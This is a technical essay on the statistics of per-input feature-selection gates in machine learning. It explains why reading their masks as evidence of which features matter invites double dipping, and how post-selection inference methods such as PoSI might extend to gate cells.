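# Selective inference when a learned gate chooses different features for each input

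## Gates that choose features, and tests chosen by the data

Feature selection means choosing a few variables, or features, from a larger set for a predictive model to use. The features might be the activity levels of several thousand genes, or a patient's age, tumour size and laboratory results. The lasso, a form of linear regression that shrinks many of its coefficients to exactly zero, chooses one set of features for a whole dataset. Since about 2018, machine-learning researchers have also built models that choose features separately for each input, so one patient's prediction may depend on age and tumour size and another's on the lymph nodes alone. People who use these models often treat the chosen features as evidence of what matters for that patient. Whether this is justified is partly a statistical question, because the same data are usually used both to choose the features and to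 judge them, and statisticians have warned since at least the 1940s that this leads to false confidence.

### The gated model

A model of this kind has a gate, or selector, and a predictor f. The gate takes an input x (a list of feature values) and returns a mask S(x), a list with a one for each feature it keeps and a zero for each it drops. Multiplying the input by the mask, entry by entry, sets the dropped features to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The predictor makes its prediction from this product alone.

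Training fits both parts at once. In the simplest version of the objective, as Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger (2021), in *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, write it, the computer looks for the gate and predictor that make the following quantity as small as possible over n training examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ [ ℓ( f(xᵢ ⊙ S(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ ‖S(xᵢ)‖₀ ]

Here yᵢ is the label, or true outcome, of example i, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. ℓ is the prediction loss, for instance the squared difference between prediction and label. ‖S(xᵢ)‖₀ counts the ones in the mask, and λ is the penalty for each. If λ is zero, there is no penalty for keeping every feature, and if λ is very large, the best gate under this objective keeps none. In between, a feature is worth keeping for an input when it lowers the loss by more than λ. The labels enter this objective, so the trained gate depends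 on them, and this dependence causes much of the statistical trouble.

Yang and colleagues motivate the design with an example of ten data points in two groups. In the first group the outcome is −2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5x₃, and in the second it is −0.5x₃ + x₄ − 2x₅. A single mask for all ten points would have to keep all five features. A gate that separates the groups needs only three for each point and, if it has learned correctly, also shows which three.

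Gradient descent, the usual training method, is poorly suited to masks of zeros and ones because a tiny change in the gate's parameters either leaves the mask unchanged or flips an entry. Designers therefore either let the entries take values between zero and one during training, or draw zero-one masks at random and estimate how to adjust the probability of keeping each feature.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced the idea of choosing different features for each input, which they called "instancewise feature selection", with a method named L2X. Their gate explains an existing model, so the y in its objective is that model's output, not the true outcome. The user sets the number of kept features in advance, and it is the same for every input. Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, in *INVASE*, let that number vary and trained the gate by a reinforcement-learning scheme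 with a third network as a baseline. Yang and colleagues' method, LSPIN, learns directly from the labels. Its relaxed masks come from *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018), which learned one mask for a whole dataset. Each mask entry is a learned number plus random noise, clipped to lie between zero and one. In LSPIN, a second network computes the learned number from the input, so the mask is specific to that input.

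In all of these, the gate and the predictor use the same features. *The Contextual Lasso* (Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn, 2023) proposes a model that gives them different ones. Its gate takes only context variables as input, and the context determines which of the other features enter a linear model and with what coefficients. The model limits the average size of the coefficients instead of penalizing the number of features. Applied to property sales in Beijing, with longitude and latitude as the context, it drops the elevator feature throughout the inner city, where older buildings seldom have elevators, and keeps it further out. *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (Sristi, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2023) also separates the context variables from the other features, but retains the penalty on the number of features.

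Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, keep the joint objective but blend each dropped feature with a random draw from that feature's distribution, where earlier methods replaced it with zero. They do this to prevent leakage, in which the mask itself carries information about the label or the features it hides. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, use no gate and fit a new sparse linear rule around each query. They suggest using the resulting feature contributions to discover biomarkers and risk genes, but acknowledge that these contributions do not capture how features influence the choice of neighbouring samples or the fitted coefficients.

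### How people read the masks

Most of the examples come from biomedicine. Yang and colleagues trained a version of LSPIN on breast cancer records to predict survival, and tabulated which features it kept for which patients. It kept age and tumour size for 57.2% of patients, and only the nodes ratio, a lymph-node variable, for 1.2%. They recommend the method to practitioners because "knowing what variables affect each patient's outcome can improve personalized treatments". This assumes that the variables the gate kept are the ones that affect the patient, which nothing in the training objective justifies. *Prostate-VarBench* (2025) applies a similar network, TabNet, to genetic variants in prostate cancer, storing the masks for each case and then summing them by feature. Treating gates as measures of importance is common enough that *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference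 for EEG* (2026) warns against using learned gates as an easy substitute for feature-importance analysis.

Ellinson and colleagues' gene ranking illustrates the difficulty. They trained their model and several others to classify breast cancers into four subtypes from the activity of 100 genes, using 572 tumours in all, and ranked the genes by the average size of their mask entries on 100 test cases. ESR1 and CCNB2 ranked highest, with averages of 0.999 and 0.951, and earlier research had already tied both to the disease. STATH came third, at 0.827, but was not in the top ten for any of the other five methods in the comparison. L2X had neither ESR1 nor CCNB2 in its top ten. They present their ranking as a way to find candidates that the literature has missed. STATH may be one, or it may be a gene that happened to fit these particular tumours. A high mask average cannot show which is true,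 because it doesn't indicate how often a gene unrelated to the subtypes would score as well.

### What a p-value and an interval promise

Statistics has standard tools for testing such statements. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a gene's activity is associated with survival. The null hypothesis is that it is not. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as inconsistent with it as the observed data. A researcher who reports a finding whenever the p-value is below 0.05 is running a 5% test, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when the gene is unrelated to survival.

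A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for an unknown quantity, called its target, such as the average effect of a treatment. A 90% interval has coverage of at least 90%, which means that if researchers collected the dataset many times and computed an interval each time by the same method, at least 90% of the intervals would contain the target. Coverage is a property of the method over many repetitions, since any single interval either contains its target or misses it.

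Both promises assume that the researcher settled on the question before looking at the data. Double dipping means using the same data to choose a hypothesis and then to test it as if it had been chosen in advance. In *Inference conditional on selection*, a review of the field, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) trace criticism of the practice to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in 1949 and quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 1992 called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". Biologists who study single cells still routinely sort the cells into clusters by gene activity and then test, on the same measurements, which genes differ between the clusters. The tutorial for Seurat, a popular software package, teaches this procedure.

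Sorting the data into groups can invalidate a test even when no one has selected a variable. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study of neurons in which a manipulation leaves the average firing rate unchanged. When the researchers split the neurons by baseline activity, they find an effect in the quiet group, which has become more active. But some neurons were in that group because their baseline reading was low by chance, and a second reading would have been higher even without the manipulation. A gate also sorts inputs into groups, one for each mask it produces, and it learns this sorting from the outcome.

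### How badly intervals fail after selection

Neufeld and colleagues measured the harm in a simple simulation. There are 100 candidates, which could be job-training programmes, each with a true mean effect and one measurement of it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation one. The analyst picks the candidate with the largest measurement and reports the classical 90% interval for its mean, which is the measurement plus or minus 1.645. Ninety-nine of the true means are zero. The remaining one is zero in the first version of the simulation, 3.5 in the second and 7 in the third. Each version has 2,000 datasets.

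When every true mean was zero, the nominal 90% interval contained the true mean in only 0.85% of the simulated datasets. A direct calculation gives a similar figure. The interval around the largest of the hundred measurements contains zero only if that measurement is below 1.645. Each measurement is below 1.645 with probability 0.95, so all hundred are with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

The review compares this procedure with two others. In the first, a regression tree splits 200 observations into two groups using whichever of 20 features best separates high outcomes from low, and the analyst reports an interval for the mean outcome of the higher group. In the second, a clustering algorithm divides 200 observations into two clusters, and the analyst reports an interval for the difference in one feature between them. The nominal 90% intervals had the following coverage.

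| Procedure | No signal | Medium signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 100 means | 0.85% | 77.9% | 88.8% |
| Higher group in a regression tree | 35.8% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Difference between two clusters | 37.0% | 85.8% | 90.6% |

The intervals in the right-hand column have nearly the right coverage, even without any correction for selection. When one candidate has a true mean of 7 and the rest have zero, that candidate wins in practically every dataset. The choice is effectively fixed in advance, so the ordinary interval covers its target at close to the stated rate. With no signal, the winner is the candidate whose estimate the noise has inflated most. Neufeld and colleagues conclude more generally that ignoring selection does the most harm when the signal behind the choice is weak compared with the noise.

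A feature that dominates the outcome everywhere, as ESR1 may do among those tumours, probably needs little protection when a gate selects it. But these models are valued for finding features that matter only for a small group. The evidence for such a feature comes from that group's rows alone, so the same true effect is harder to distinguish from noise than it would be across the whole dataset. Explanations that are specific to fewer inputs are therefore closer to the left-hand column.

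### A gate let loose on noise

An invented example applies the same arithmetic to a gate. A dataset contains 1,000 people, each with a label and ten features that are pure noise, unrelated to the label and to one another. The gate divides the people into five groups of 200 and keeps one feature in each. Each group is a gate cell, meaning a set of inputs for which the gate chooses the same subset of features. Two groups count as separate cells even if they keep the same feature. For simplicity, the borders between cells are fixed in advance, and only the choice of feature depends on the labels.

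If the predictor can fit a separate straight line in each cell and the loss is squared error, training minimizes the loss by having the gate keep the feature most strongly correlated, positively or negatively, with the label among those 200 people. That feature also has the smallest p-value. An analyst then sees that the gate has kept feature 7 for these people and runs an ordinary 5% test of it on the same 200 rows.

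If the analyst had named feature 7 beforehand, the chance of a false alarm would be 5%. But the feature was selected using the data, so the test is significant whenever a test of any of the ten features would have been. If the ten tests are independent, the probability that none is significant is 0.95^10, so the cell's pick is significant with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Across the five cells there are fifty tests, and at least one cell's pick is significant with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. On average, two of the five picks are significant. The analyst would conclude, with p-values as support, that different features drive the outcome for different kinds of people, even though no feature in the data has any effect.

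The penalty λ on each feature kept reduces the number of noise features that get through, but those that do are the ones that fit the label best by chance. Suppose the gate can also keep no features, and the label has variance one within each cell. Keeping a single feature then lowers the penalized loss only if its squared correlation with the label exceeds λ. In a cell of 200 people, a squared correlation of about 0.019 gives p = 0.05. With λ at 0.02, the gate keeps no features in most cells, and every noise feature it does keep is "significant" when the analyst tests it on the same rows.

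Double dipping may be a larger or smaller problem for a real gate than for this one. A real gate usually learns the borders of its cells from the labels too, which gives it more chances to fit noise than fifty tests would. But a smooth network cannot choose features independently in every region of the data, and an analyst may have new data on which to test an already trained gate. Statisticians have developed corrections for selection, mostly for procedures that choose once for a whole dataset, such as the lasso. There appears to be no published theory for a gate that chooses features for each input while training alongside its predictor. When does such a gate cause double dipping, which known corrections then apply, and what mistakes in interpreting its choices can no statistical correction fix?

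## Three claims that "the model relies on this feature" can make

In the invented dataset of pure noise, the analyst was wrong to conclude that feature 7 drives the outcome for one group of people. But the trained model does rely on feature 7 for that group, because the predictor has fitted a line to it and a different value would give a different prediction. People read masks as evidence for both kinds of claim, and for a third about how much a model relies on a feature across a whole population, but chance affects each claim differently.

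### One output, many inputs, and the world

The single-input claim is that the trained model relies on feature j for a particular input, meaning that some other value of j would change the output if the other features stayed the same. Anyone who can run the model can check this by trying other values of j. The trained model is a fixed function, so nothing in the claim is random. Selection bias cannot arise, even though the same data trained the model and led the gate to choose feature j, because the claim is only about how this model behaves, however badly it has overfitted.

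The checker still has to decide which values to try and how large a change counts. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2019) points out that any change to a feature will alter a model's output at least numerically, so a test of "no effect" would always reject. It instead calls a feature important only if the output is surprising compared with the outputs for values drawn from an uninformative distribution. These draws are random, but the checker makes them and can make as many as the test needs.

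The population claim is that the model depends on j to some degree over inputs of a certain kind. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure this by replacing each case's value of j with the value from another randomly chosen case. Their "model reliance" is the expected loss after the swap divided by the expected loss before it. If this ratio is 1, the claim is false. The model is still fixed, but the cases used to evaluate it are a random sample, so the estimated ratio has a margin of error.

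Selection bias can enter here in two ways. First, an analyst may evaluate the model on its own training data, whose noise it has partly fitted. Fisher and colleagues show that their estimates of the two losses are unbiased if the model was fixed beforehand. They also prove error bounds that hold for all models in a class at once, which would allow reuse of the training data, but they call the resulting intervals impractically wide. Second, an analyst may compute the ratio for a hundred features on fresh data and report the highest, which will tend to be too high for the same reason as the largest of a hundred means.

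The world claim is that the outcome itself depends on j, given the other features. It is false if j adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026), which catalogues the ways a feature can be irrelevant, calls this the conditional null. Outcomes are noisy here, since two patients with identical features may have different ones, and the noise that made the gate choose j is also present when the analyst tests j on the same data. Statisticians developed classical post-selection inference for this kind of claim.

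*Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models*, by Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), is a recent example. They treat the inputs as fixed and each response as an unknown mean plus Gaussian noise. They test the reduction in loss that a feature would bring if the model could be fitted to the means themselves, because noise alone can produce a reduction in the observed data. They measure this effect only in combination with the other selected features, so the test would have had a different target if the noise had led to a different selection.

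The claims about the model and the claim about the world can disagree even without sampling error. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature is irrelevant to a function exactly when it is irrelevant to the outcome, but they assume that the function produces the outcome without noise, that the other features do not determine the feature in question, and that some smoothness conditions hold. Clinical outcomes violate the first assumption, and a table with duplicate columns violates the second. The claim about the world is also not causal. A drug that works only by lowering blood pressure adds nothing to a prediction that already includes the later blood pressure, although giving the drug changes the outcome.

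### What the output depends on

People often defend reading the mask as an explanation by saying that the model uses only the selected features. To see how far this is true, write the whole model, gate included, as

F(x) = g( S(x), x_S )

Here x_S is the list of values that the mask S(x) keeps, and g is the predictor. The mask is a separate argument because few real measurements are exactly zero, so the zeros in the predictor's input usually indicate which features are missing.

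The statement is true of g, which receives only the mask and the values of the kept features. If a dropped feature changes but the mask doesn't, the output stays the same. The statement is false of F, because the gate reads the whole input to compute S(x), so a change in a dropped feature can change the mask and, through it, the output. This is the only way a dropped feature can affect the output, but the effect can be as large as any other.

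*Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of a model that scores film reviews. If a review contains "very good", the model selects "very" and returns 1. For "not good" it selects "not" and returns 0.1, and for any other use of "good" it selects "good" and returns 0.8. Otherwise it selects nothing and returns 0.5. Given "The movie was very good", it passes only "very" to the predictor. Replacing "good" with "long" lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, so the output relies on "good" even though the predictor never received that word.

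A mask of this kind can look reasonable. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a gate that classifies a text as negative because it contains the word "Iran" and then passes the word "disappointed" to the predictor. Someone who saw only the mask would think the model had responded to the writer's disappointment.

Trained gates respond to words other than the ones they keep. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained two gated models on sentences from film reviews, then replaced single words with near-synonyms. In the more accurate model, about a third of the replacements changed which words the gate kept, and over 70% of these selection changes were at a word other than the replaced one. Zheng and colleagues counted only replacements that left the predicted label unchanged, so the experiment shows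 that the mask depends on the surrounding text but doesn't show whether the label does. They argue that accepting a mask without knowing why the gate chose it is little different from accepting a black box's prediction.

### Switch features and the café

Some features matter mainly because they determine which case applies. Ellinson and colleagues call them switch features. The values of a switch feature fall into ranges, and within a range the exact value adds no information about the outcome. In their café example, profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is 20°C or above. Temperature matters every day because it determines which formula applies.

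Suppose the cold-weather profit is $2 per coffee plus $3 per hot chocolate, and the warm-weather profit is $2 per coffee, $3 per iced coffee and $2 per iced tea. (The prices and the rule that iced drinks earn nothing in the cold are invented.) On a cold day at 19°C, the café sells 100 coffees, 40 hot chocolates, 10 iced coffees and 10 iced teas, for a profit of $320. A mask with every relevant feature would keep temperature, coffee and hot chocolate, at a penalty of 3λ. But the gate reads the temperature before it chooses the mask. If it drops temperature on all cold days and keeps it on warm ones, the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means cold. The predictions are then just as good and the penalty on cold days is only 2λ, so the mask without temperature scores better on the training objective.

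Ellinson and colleagues prove that a saving of this kind exists for any switch feature when the model replaces dropped features with a fixed value. In their experiments, two earlier gates missed the switch feature for nearly half of the inputs. In the café, the gate can go further and drop temperature all year, since the predictor can infer which formula to use from the choice of drinks. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves this for outcomes that follow a decision tree whose branches end in different sets of features. Its medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal value makes heart imaging the informative test, and a normal value may make a chest X-ray more useful. A gate could keep the result of the right test for each patient and never keep troponin.

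If the temperature rises from 19°C to 21°C and the sales stay the same, the gate selects coffee, iced coffee and iced tea, and the prediction falls from $320 to $250. The single-input and world claims about temperature are both true, even though neither mask contains temperature. The population claim is also true, because exchanging temperatures between days would often make the predictor use the wrong formula.

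A change from 15°C to 16°C, however, would leave the output unchanged. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish a local null, where a feature has no effect within some small neighbourhood of an input, from a global null, where it has no effect anywhere. For a gate with zero-one masks, an unselected feature is locally null at any input that is not on the border of a gate cell. "The model uses only the selected features" is thus correct for small enough changes, and a method that measured importance by the slope of the output would give the unselected features zero importance. If mask entries can take values between zero and one, the claim may fail even for small changes, because a small change in temperature can shift the weight on each drink.

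### Two copies of one measurement

*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) mentions data that record height in both centimetres and inches. If a gate incurs a penalty of λ for each feature it keeps, keeping both increases the penalty without adding information. Suppose the gate always keeps centimetres and its choice of mask does not depend on inches.

The single-input claim is then true of centimetres, if the predictor uses height at all, and false of inches. Checking it requires changing one copy of height without the other. No real person could have the resulting measurements, but the model will still return an output. The population claim is also true only of centimetres. It applies only to this model, and another that used inches would predict equally well. Fisher and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models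 that predict almost as well as a reference model. For either copy of height, the lowest reliance would be zero.

The world claim is false for each copy. Given height in inches, height in centimetres adds nothing, and vice versa. Height may matter a great deal, but only a claim about the pair can express this. Raskutti and colleagues simulated this problem with three pairs of near-copies, twelve noise features and 500 observations. They scored each feature by how much worse a model predicted when refitted without it. Because each one's near-copy could replace it, the six features that produced the outcome scored about as low as the noise features.

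A per-input gate could keep centimetres for some patients and inches for others, because the loss and the penalty would be the same either way. A table of its masks would then seem to show two kinds of patient, a problem that a method with a single mask cannot have. Neither more data nor a correction for selection would determine which copy the gate should keep, because the ambiguity does not come from noise.

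### A feature in every mask that changes nothing

The opposite of the missing thermometer is a feature that the gate keeps for every input even though its value never changes the output. L2X can produce such a feature if the user sets the number of kept features too high, because the gate must still select that many. Camburu and colleagues describe another cause. The model they studied was penalized during training for selecting scattered words, so it may have kept words like "the" and "a" only to join up a phrase.

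Both claims about the model are false for such a feature. Changing its value never changes the output, and scrambling its values leaves the loss the same. The claim about the world could still be true, because the outcome may depend on the feature in a way the predictor failed to learn. The feature's average mask entry is exactly 1, so it would rank first by average mask size, ahead even of ESR1 among the breast cancer genes. Fisher and colleagues similarly point out that when a sparse method such as the lasso includes a variable, this does not show how much the model relies on it.

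Camburu and colleagues look for kept words that matter by removing them one at a time from the predictor's input and checking whether the output changes by more than a set threshold. If it changes less, they leave the word's status open, because a word can matter in combination with others even if removing it alone has little effect.

### When only one output matters

It is sometimes reasonable to hold that only the single-input claim matters and that it needs no statistics. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) discuss such a case in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. An applicant refused a loan wants to know what to change, and the answer depends on the bank's model, even if that model is wrong about who repays. Chen and colleagues trained a model on data from a lending site and ranked each applicant's features in two ways. The first ranking gave credit only to features in the model's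 formula, while the second also gave credit to features correlated with them. They then set the top-ranked features to their average values, one after another. Following the first ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more.

The ranking that served the loan applicant better did worse when the question was about biology. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a lasso. The ranking that shared credit among correlated genes recovered more of the 40, because the lasso tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group.

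The objection is correct that the applicant needs no p-value. But the applicant does need someone to change the features and rerun the whole model, including the gate, because the mask alone does not settle even the single-input claim. Researchers who use gates also rarely stop at one case. Yang and colleagues pooled their masks over many patients, as did Ellinson and colleagues. An average of masks is an estimate for a population of patients rather than a fact about one output, and a list of candidate genes is a claim about the disease.

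The mask entries for STATH, the unexpected gene in the breast cancer ranking, averaged 0.827 over 100 test patients. Entries between zero and one with that mean have a standard deviation of at most 0.38, so the standard error of the average is at most 0.038. The fourth gene, C6orf26, averaged 0.804, so the two might well rank in the opposite order for another 100 patients. This standard error covers only the choice of test patients. The gate learned its masks from the noisy labels of the other 472 tumours, and training on a new set of tumours could change the masks of all 100 test patients at once.

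## PoSI: intervals that hold whatever rule chose the features

If a new set of tumours could change every mask, an interval for the effect of a selected gene must also allow for the genes that the gate might have selected instead. In linear regression, Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013) did this in *Valid Post-Selection Inference* with a method called PoSI, which replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 standard errors in a 95% interval with a larger one. The intervals then have at least 95% coverage whatever rule chose the features, even if nobody can write the rule down. But the rule must choose one set of features for the whole dataset, and a per-input gate chooses a set for each input. Extending the method to a gate can widen the intervals very little or make them too wide to be useful, depending on what the gate learns from the labels.

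### The coefficient of a feature in a submodel

A submodel is a regression that uses only a chosen subset M of the features. Let μ be the list of expected outcomes for the n cases in the data, and let X_M be the table of their values for the features in M. The target of inference is the list of coefficients that brings the submodel as close as possible to μ:

β_M = the b that minimizes ‖μ − X_M b‖²

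The entry for feature j, β(j, M), is the coefficient of j in submodel M. The submodel does not have to be correct, because the target is only the best approximation these features allow.

The same feature can have a different coefficient in each submodel. In an example from Berk and colleagues, younger people are less likely to buy a new gadget when age is the only feature in the regression, but more likely to buy it when compared with older people who have the same income. The coefficient of age therefore changes sign when income enters the submodel, and both coefficients are correct because they measure different relationships. With p features, the submodels have p·2^(p−1) coefficients in total. Ten features give 5,120 coefficients (Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues, 2018, *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression*), about ten times the number of observations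 in a dataset of 500.

Some statisticians prefer a single target for each feature, its coefficient in the model that contains all of them. *TwinPoSI* (Wang, Li and Li, 2026) gives a simulated example with 303 features in which the first has a coefficient of 1 in the full model. In one run, the lasso selected 45 features and omitted 61 that had weak effects. The first feature's coefficient in the selected submodel was about −0.598, because it had absorbed the effects of omitted features. An interval entirely below zero could therefore be correct for the submodel but have the wrong sign for the full model. Berk and colleagues argue, however, that the full model often has no special status, since researchers seldom measure every relevant variable and those they do measure may be partly redundant.

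A gate's mask shows which features the predictor used together, so the submodel coefficient is the natural target for someone reading the mask. This coefficient describes the outcome rather than the trained model, but it supports a weaker claim about the world than a coefficient that adjusts for all the other features. For example, height in centimetres adds no information once height in inches is known, but it can have a large coefficient in a submodel that omits inches.

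### How the multiplier works

Write M̂ for the submodel that the data led the analyst to choose. PoSI reports, for each feature j in it, the estimated coefficient plus or minus K standard errors. The guarantee is that, in at least 95% of datasets, these intervals contain β(j, M̂) for every selected feature at once. To find K, Berk and colleagues consider the t-statistic of each coefficient, which is the estimate minus its target, divided by the standard error. K is the smallest number for which

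P( the largest |t(j, M)| over all submodels M and all features j in M is at most K ) ≥ 0.95

Subtracting the target from each estimate leaves only noise, so K depends on the inputs but not on the true coefficients. A computer can find K before anyone sees the outcomes. It generates a list of random noise values, calculates every t-statistic in every submodel and records the largest. It repeats this many times and sets K to the 95th percentile of these maxima.

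In at least 95% of datasets, no t-statistic exceeds K, so every interval in every submodel contains its target, including those in the selected submodel. This holds however the submodel was selected, so analysts may try several algorithms, look at plots and change their minds.

The classical interval, with its multiplier of 1.96, requires the selection to be independent of the data, but PoSI does not. If the choice of features was independent of the outcomes, 1.96 is enough, and PoSI only makes the intervals wider than necessary. Berk and colleagues add that, when the inputs are treated as fixed, choosing features by looking at the inputs alone does not invalidate classical inference. A gate does not qualify merely because it reads only inputs when it runs, since its parameters depend on the labels used in training.

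The 95% coverage is an average over all datasets, including those that lead to different feature choices. PoSI does not guarantee conditional coverage, which averages only over the datasets that lead to the same choice.

### Why a smaller multiplier would not do

Kuchibhotla and colleagues prove that intervals valid for every possible selection rule must cover all the targets at once, even if the analyst reports only a few. Suppose that in more than 5% of datasets at least one submodel has an interval that misses its target. A rule that selects such a submodel whenever there is one will then report a wrong interval in more than 5% of datasets, so the 95% guarantee fails for that rule. The proof relies only on a list of possible targets and a choice among them, not on regression, so it also applies to targets defined within gate cells.

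No analyst could follow this rule, because it requires knowing the true targets. But Berk and colleagues describe a realistic rule that also needs the full K, which is to select the submodel with the most significant coefficient. When no feature has any effect, the t-statistic reported under this rule is the largest one, which K has to exceed. The gate in the invented pure-noise dataset does the same within each cell, where it keeps the feature with the smallest p-value, so PoSI is not too cautious for that gate.

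PoSI can be conservative for other rules. Kammer, Dunkler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research*, expect it to be very conservative with the lasso, since it guards against choices that the lasso would never make. In their simulations, however, only the most conservative of the methods they compared reached the intended coverage in every scenario.

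K depends on the correlations between the features. It is smallest when the features are orthogonal, which for centred features means uncorrelated in the data. Each feature then has the same coefficient in every submodel, so the 5,120 targets for ten features reduce to ten. For orthogonal features, K grows like √(2 log p) as the number of features p grows. For correlated features it can grow much faster, but Berk and colleagues show that it is at most about 0.866√p when p is large. For 100 features the two formulas give 3.0 and 8.7. The first is only a rough guide at this size, since the exact value for orthogonal features is 3.47.

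Zhang (2013), in *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection*, derives the upper limit on K. The L = p·2^(p−1) t-statistics are all combinations of only p independent pieces of noise. The largest of L standard normal variables built from p such pieces is at most about √(p(1 − L^(−2/(p−1)))) when p is large. As p grows, L^(−2/(p−1)) approaches 1/4, which leaves √(3p/4), or 0.866√p. Berk and colleagues constructed features that reach 0.6363√p, but when they wrote, nobody had found any that reach the upper limit. Zhang also shows that if no submodel may contain more than m features, K grows no faster than √(m log(p/m)), up to a constant factor, so K grows more slowly for gates that keep only a few features.

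### What PoSI assumes

PoSI lets the selection rule do anything, but it makes several assumptions about everything else.

- **Fixed inputs.** The repeated datasets behind the 95% all have the same inputs and differ only in the noise in their outcomes. This noise is normal, with the same variance for every case.
- **A valid estimate of the noise.** The estimate must be independent of all the coefficient estimates, so it cannot come from the selected submodel. The usual source is the error left over by the full model, provided that the full model is correct and there are more cases than features. Repeated measurements or a second dataset can also supply it.
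- **Linear targets.** Each target is a coefficient in a linear regression. If a gate's predictor is a neural network, the interval describes the best linear approximation to the outcome and not the function that the network has learned.
- **One submodel for all rows.** The selection rule takes in the whole list of outcomes and returns a single subset of features.

Kuchibhotla and colleagues drop the first assumption, including normal noise and equal variances. Their method is also much faster to compute than that of Berk and colleagues, whose programs could handle only about 20 features. But its coverage is only approximate in finite samples, and its most basic version gives a joint region for all the selected coefficients instead of a simple interval for each. The analyst must still list the candidate features, including any products of two features to be searched, before looking at the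 data.

Even work on differences between patients still makes the last assumption. *Valid post-selection inference for penalized G-estimation* (Jaman, Ertefaie and colleagues, 2025) extends Kuchibhotla and colleagues' method to features that change the effect of a treatment. The paper uses it to study which characteristics of dialysis patients alter the effect of being treated at one clinic instead of another. The effect can differ from patient to patient, but the selected characteristics are the same for everyone.

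A per-input gate breaks this assumption because it returns a separate subset for each row, S(x₁), S(x₂) and so on. When the gate keeps feature 7 for 200 people out of 1,000, the relevant coefficient is the slope of the outcome on feature 7 among those 200. PoSI's list of targets includes the slope among all 1,000 people but not this one, so its value of K does not guarantee coverage for the slope among the 200.

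### An interval for the prediction at one input

Bachoc, Leeb and Pötscher (2014), in *Valid confidence intervals for post-model-selection predictors*, come closer to the per-input case. They consider a new input x₀, such as a new patient's measurements. Their target is the prediction that the selected submodel would make for x₀ if its coefficients were exactly right, not the patient's actual outcome, which would vary around that prediction. They consider this target somewhat easier to interpret than the selected coefficients because it is always a single number, whereas the number of coefficients depends on the submodel.

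The multiplier is still the 95th percentile of the largest t-statistic over all submodels, but it now depends on x₀, including the features that the selected submodel ignores, because other submodels use them. If nobody has measured those features, perhaps because the tests are expensive or invasive, a larger multiplier allows for any values they might have.

Intervals for predictions sometimes have to be much wider than intervals for coefficients. For orthogonal features, the multiplier for coefficients grows only like √(2 log p), but Bachoc and colleagues show that for some inputs the multiplier for predictions grows at least as fast as 0.6363√p. This can happen because a prediction adds up contributions from many features, and a selection rule can choose the features whose errors all shift the sum in the same direction.

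The interval is specific to x₀, but the analyst selects one submodel from the training data and applies it to every new input. With a gate, x₀ also determines which submodel applies. This causes little difficulty if the borders of the gate cells were fixed before anyone saw the outcomes, because the analyst can apply the method to the training rows in the cell that contains x₀. With ten features and a known noise level, a multiplier of 4.28 is enough for every submodel and every new input in that cell. This multiplier comes from a method Henry Scheffé published in 1959, which covers all linear combinations of a set of coefficients at once.

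### The price of separate choices in each cell

None of these works covers per-input gates, so the thresholds below are a new calculation from their definitions. The calculation uses the invented dataset of 1,000 people and ten features, with a few simplifications. Each feature is either 1 or −1, the features are orthogonal within every cell, and the noise has a known standard deviation of one. The gate keeps one feature in each cell, and the regression line passes through the origin.

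With five fixed cells, PoSI only requires splitting each feature into five columns, one per cell. The column for feature 7 in cell 3 contains the values of feature 7 for the people in cell 3 and zeros for everyone else. The gate's five choices together form a single subset of the 50 columns, so Berk and colleagues' theorem applies without modification. The 50 columns are orthogonal, so their t-statistics are independent. Each stays within ±K with probability 2Φ(K) − 1, where Φ(K) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below K, so K solves (2Φ(K) − 1)^50 = 0.95. The other exact values in the table come from the same equation with a different exponent.

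| What the labels decide | Number of t-statistics | Threshold for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.96 |
| One feature for everyone | 10 | 2.80 |
| One feature in each of 5 fixed cells | 50 | 3.28 |
| One feature in each of 50 fixed cells | 500 | 3.88 |
| One feature in each of 5 cells, with borders from a list of 1,000 divisions | 50,000 | at most 4.89 |

Using 2.80 in each of the five cells gives a 5% chance of a false alarm in each one and a 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%, chance of at least one. Raising the threshold to 3.28 reduces the chance of at least one to 5% and makes each interval only 17% wider. If the features are correlated and the gate may keep any number of them, each cell has 5,120 targets and the five cells have 25,600. By the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among all the tests, the threshold needed is then at most 4.76.

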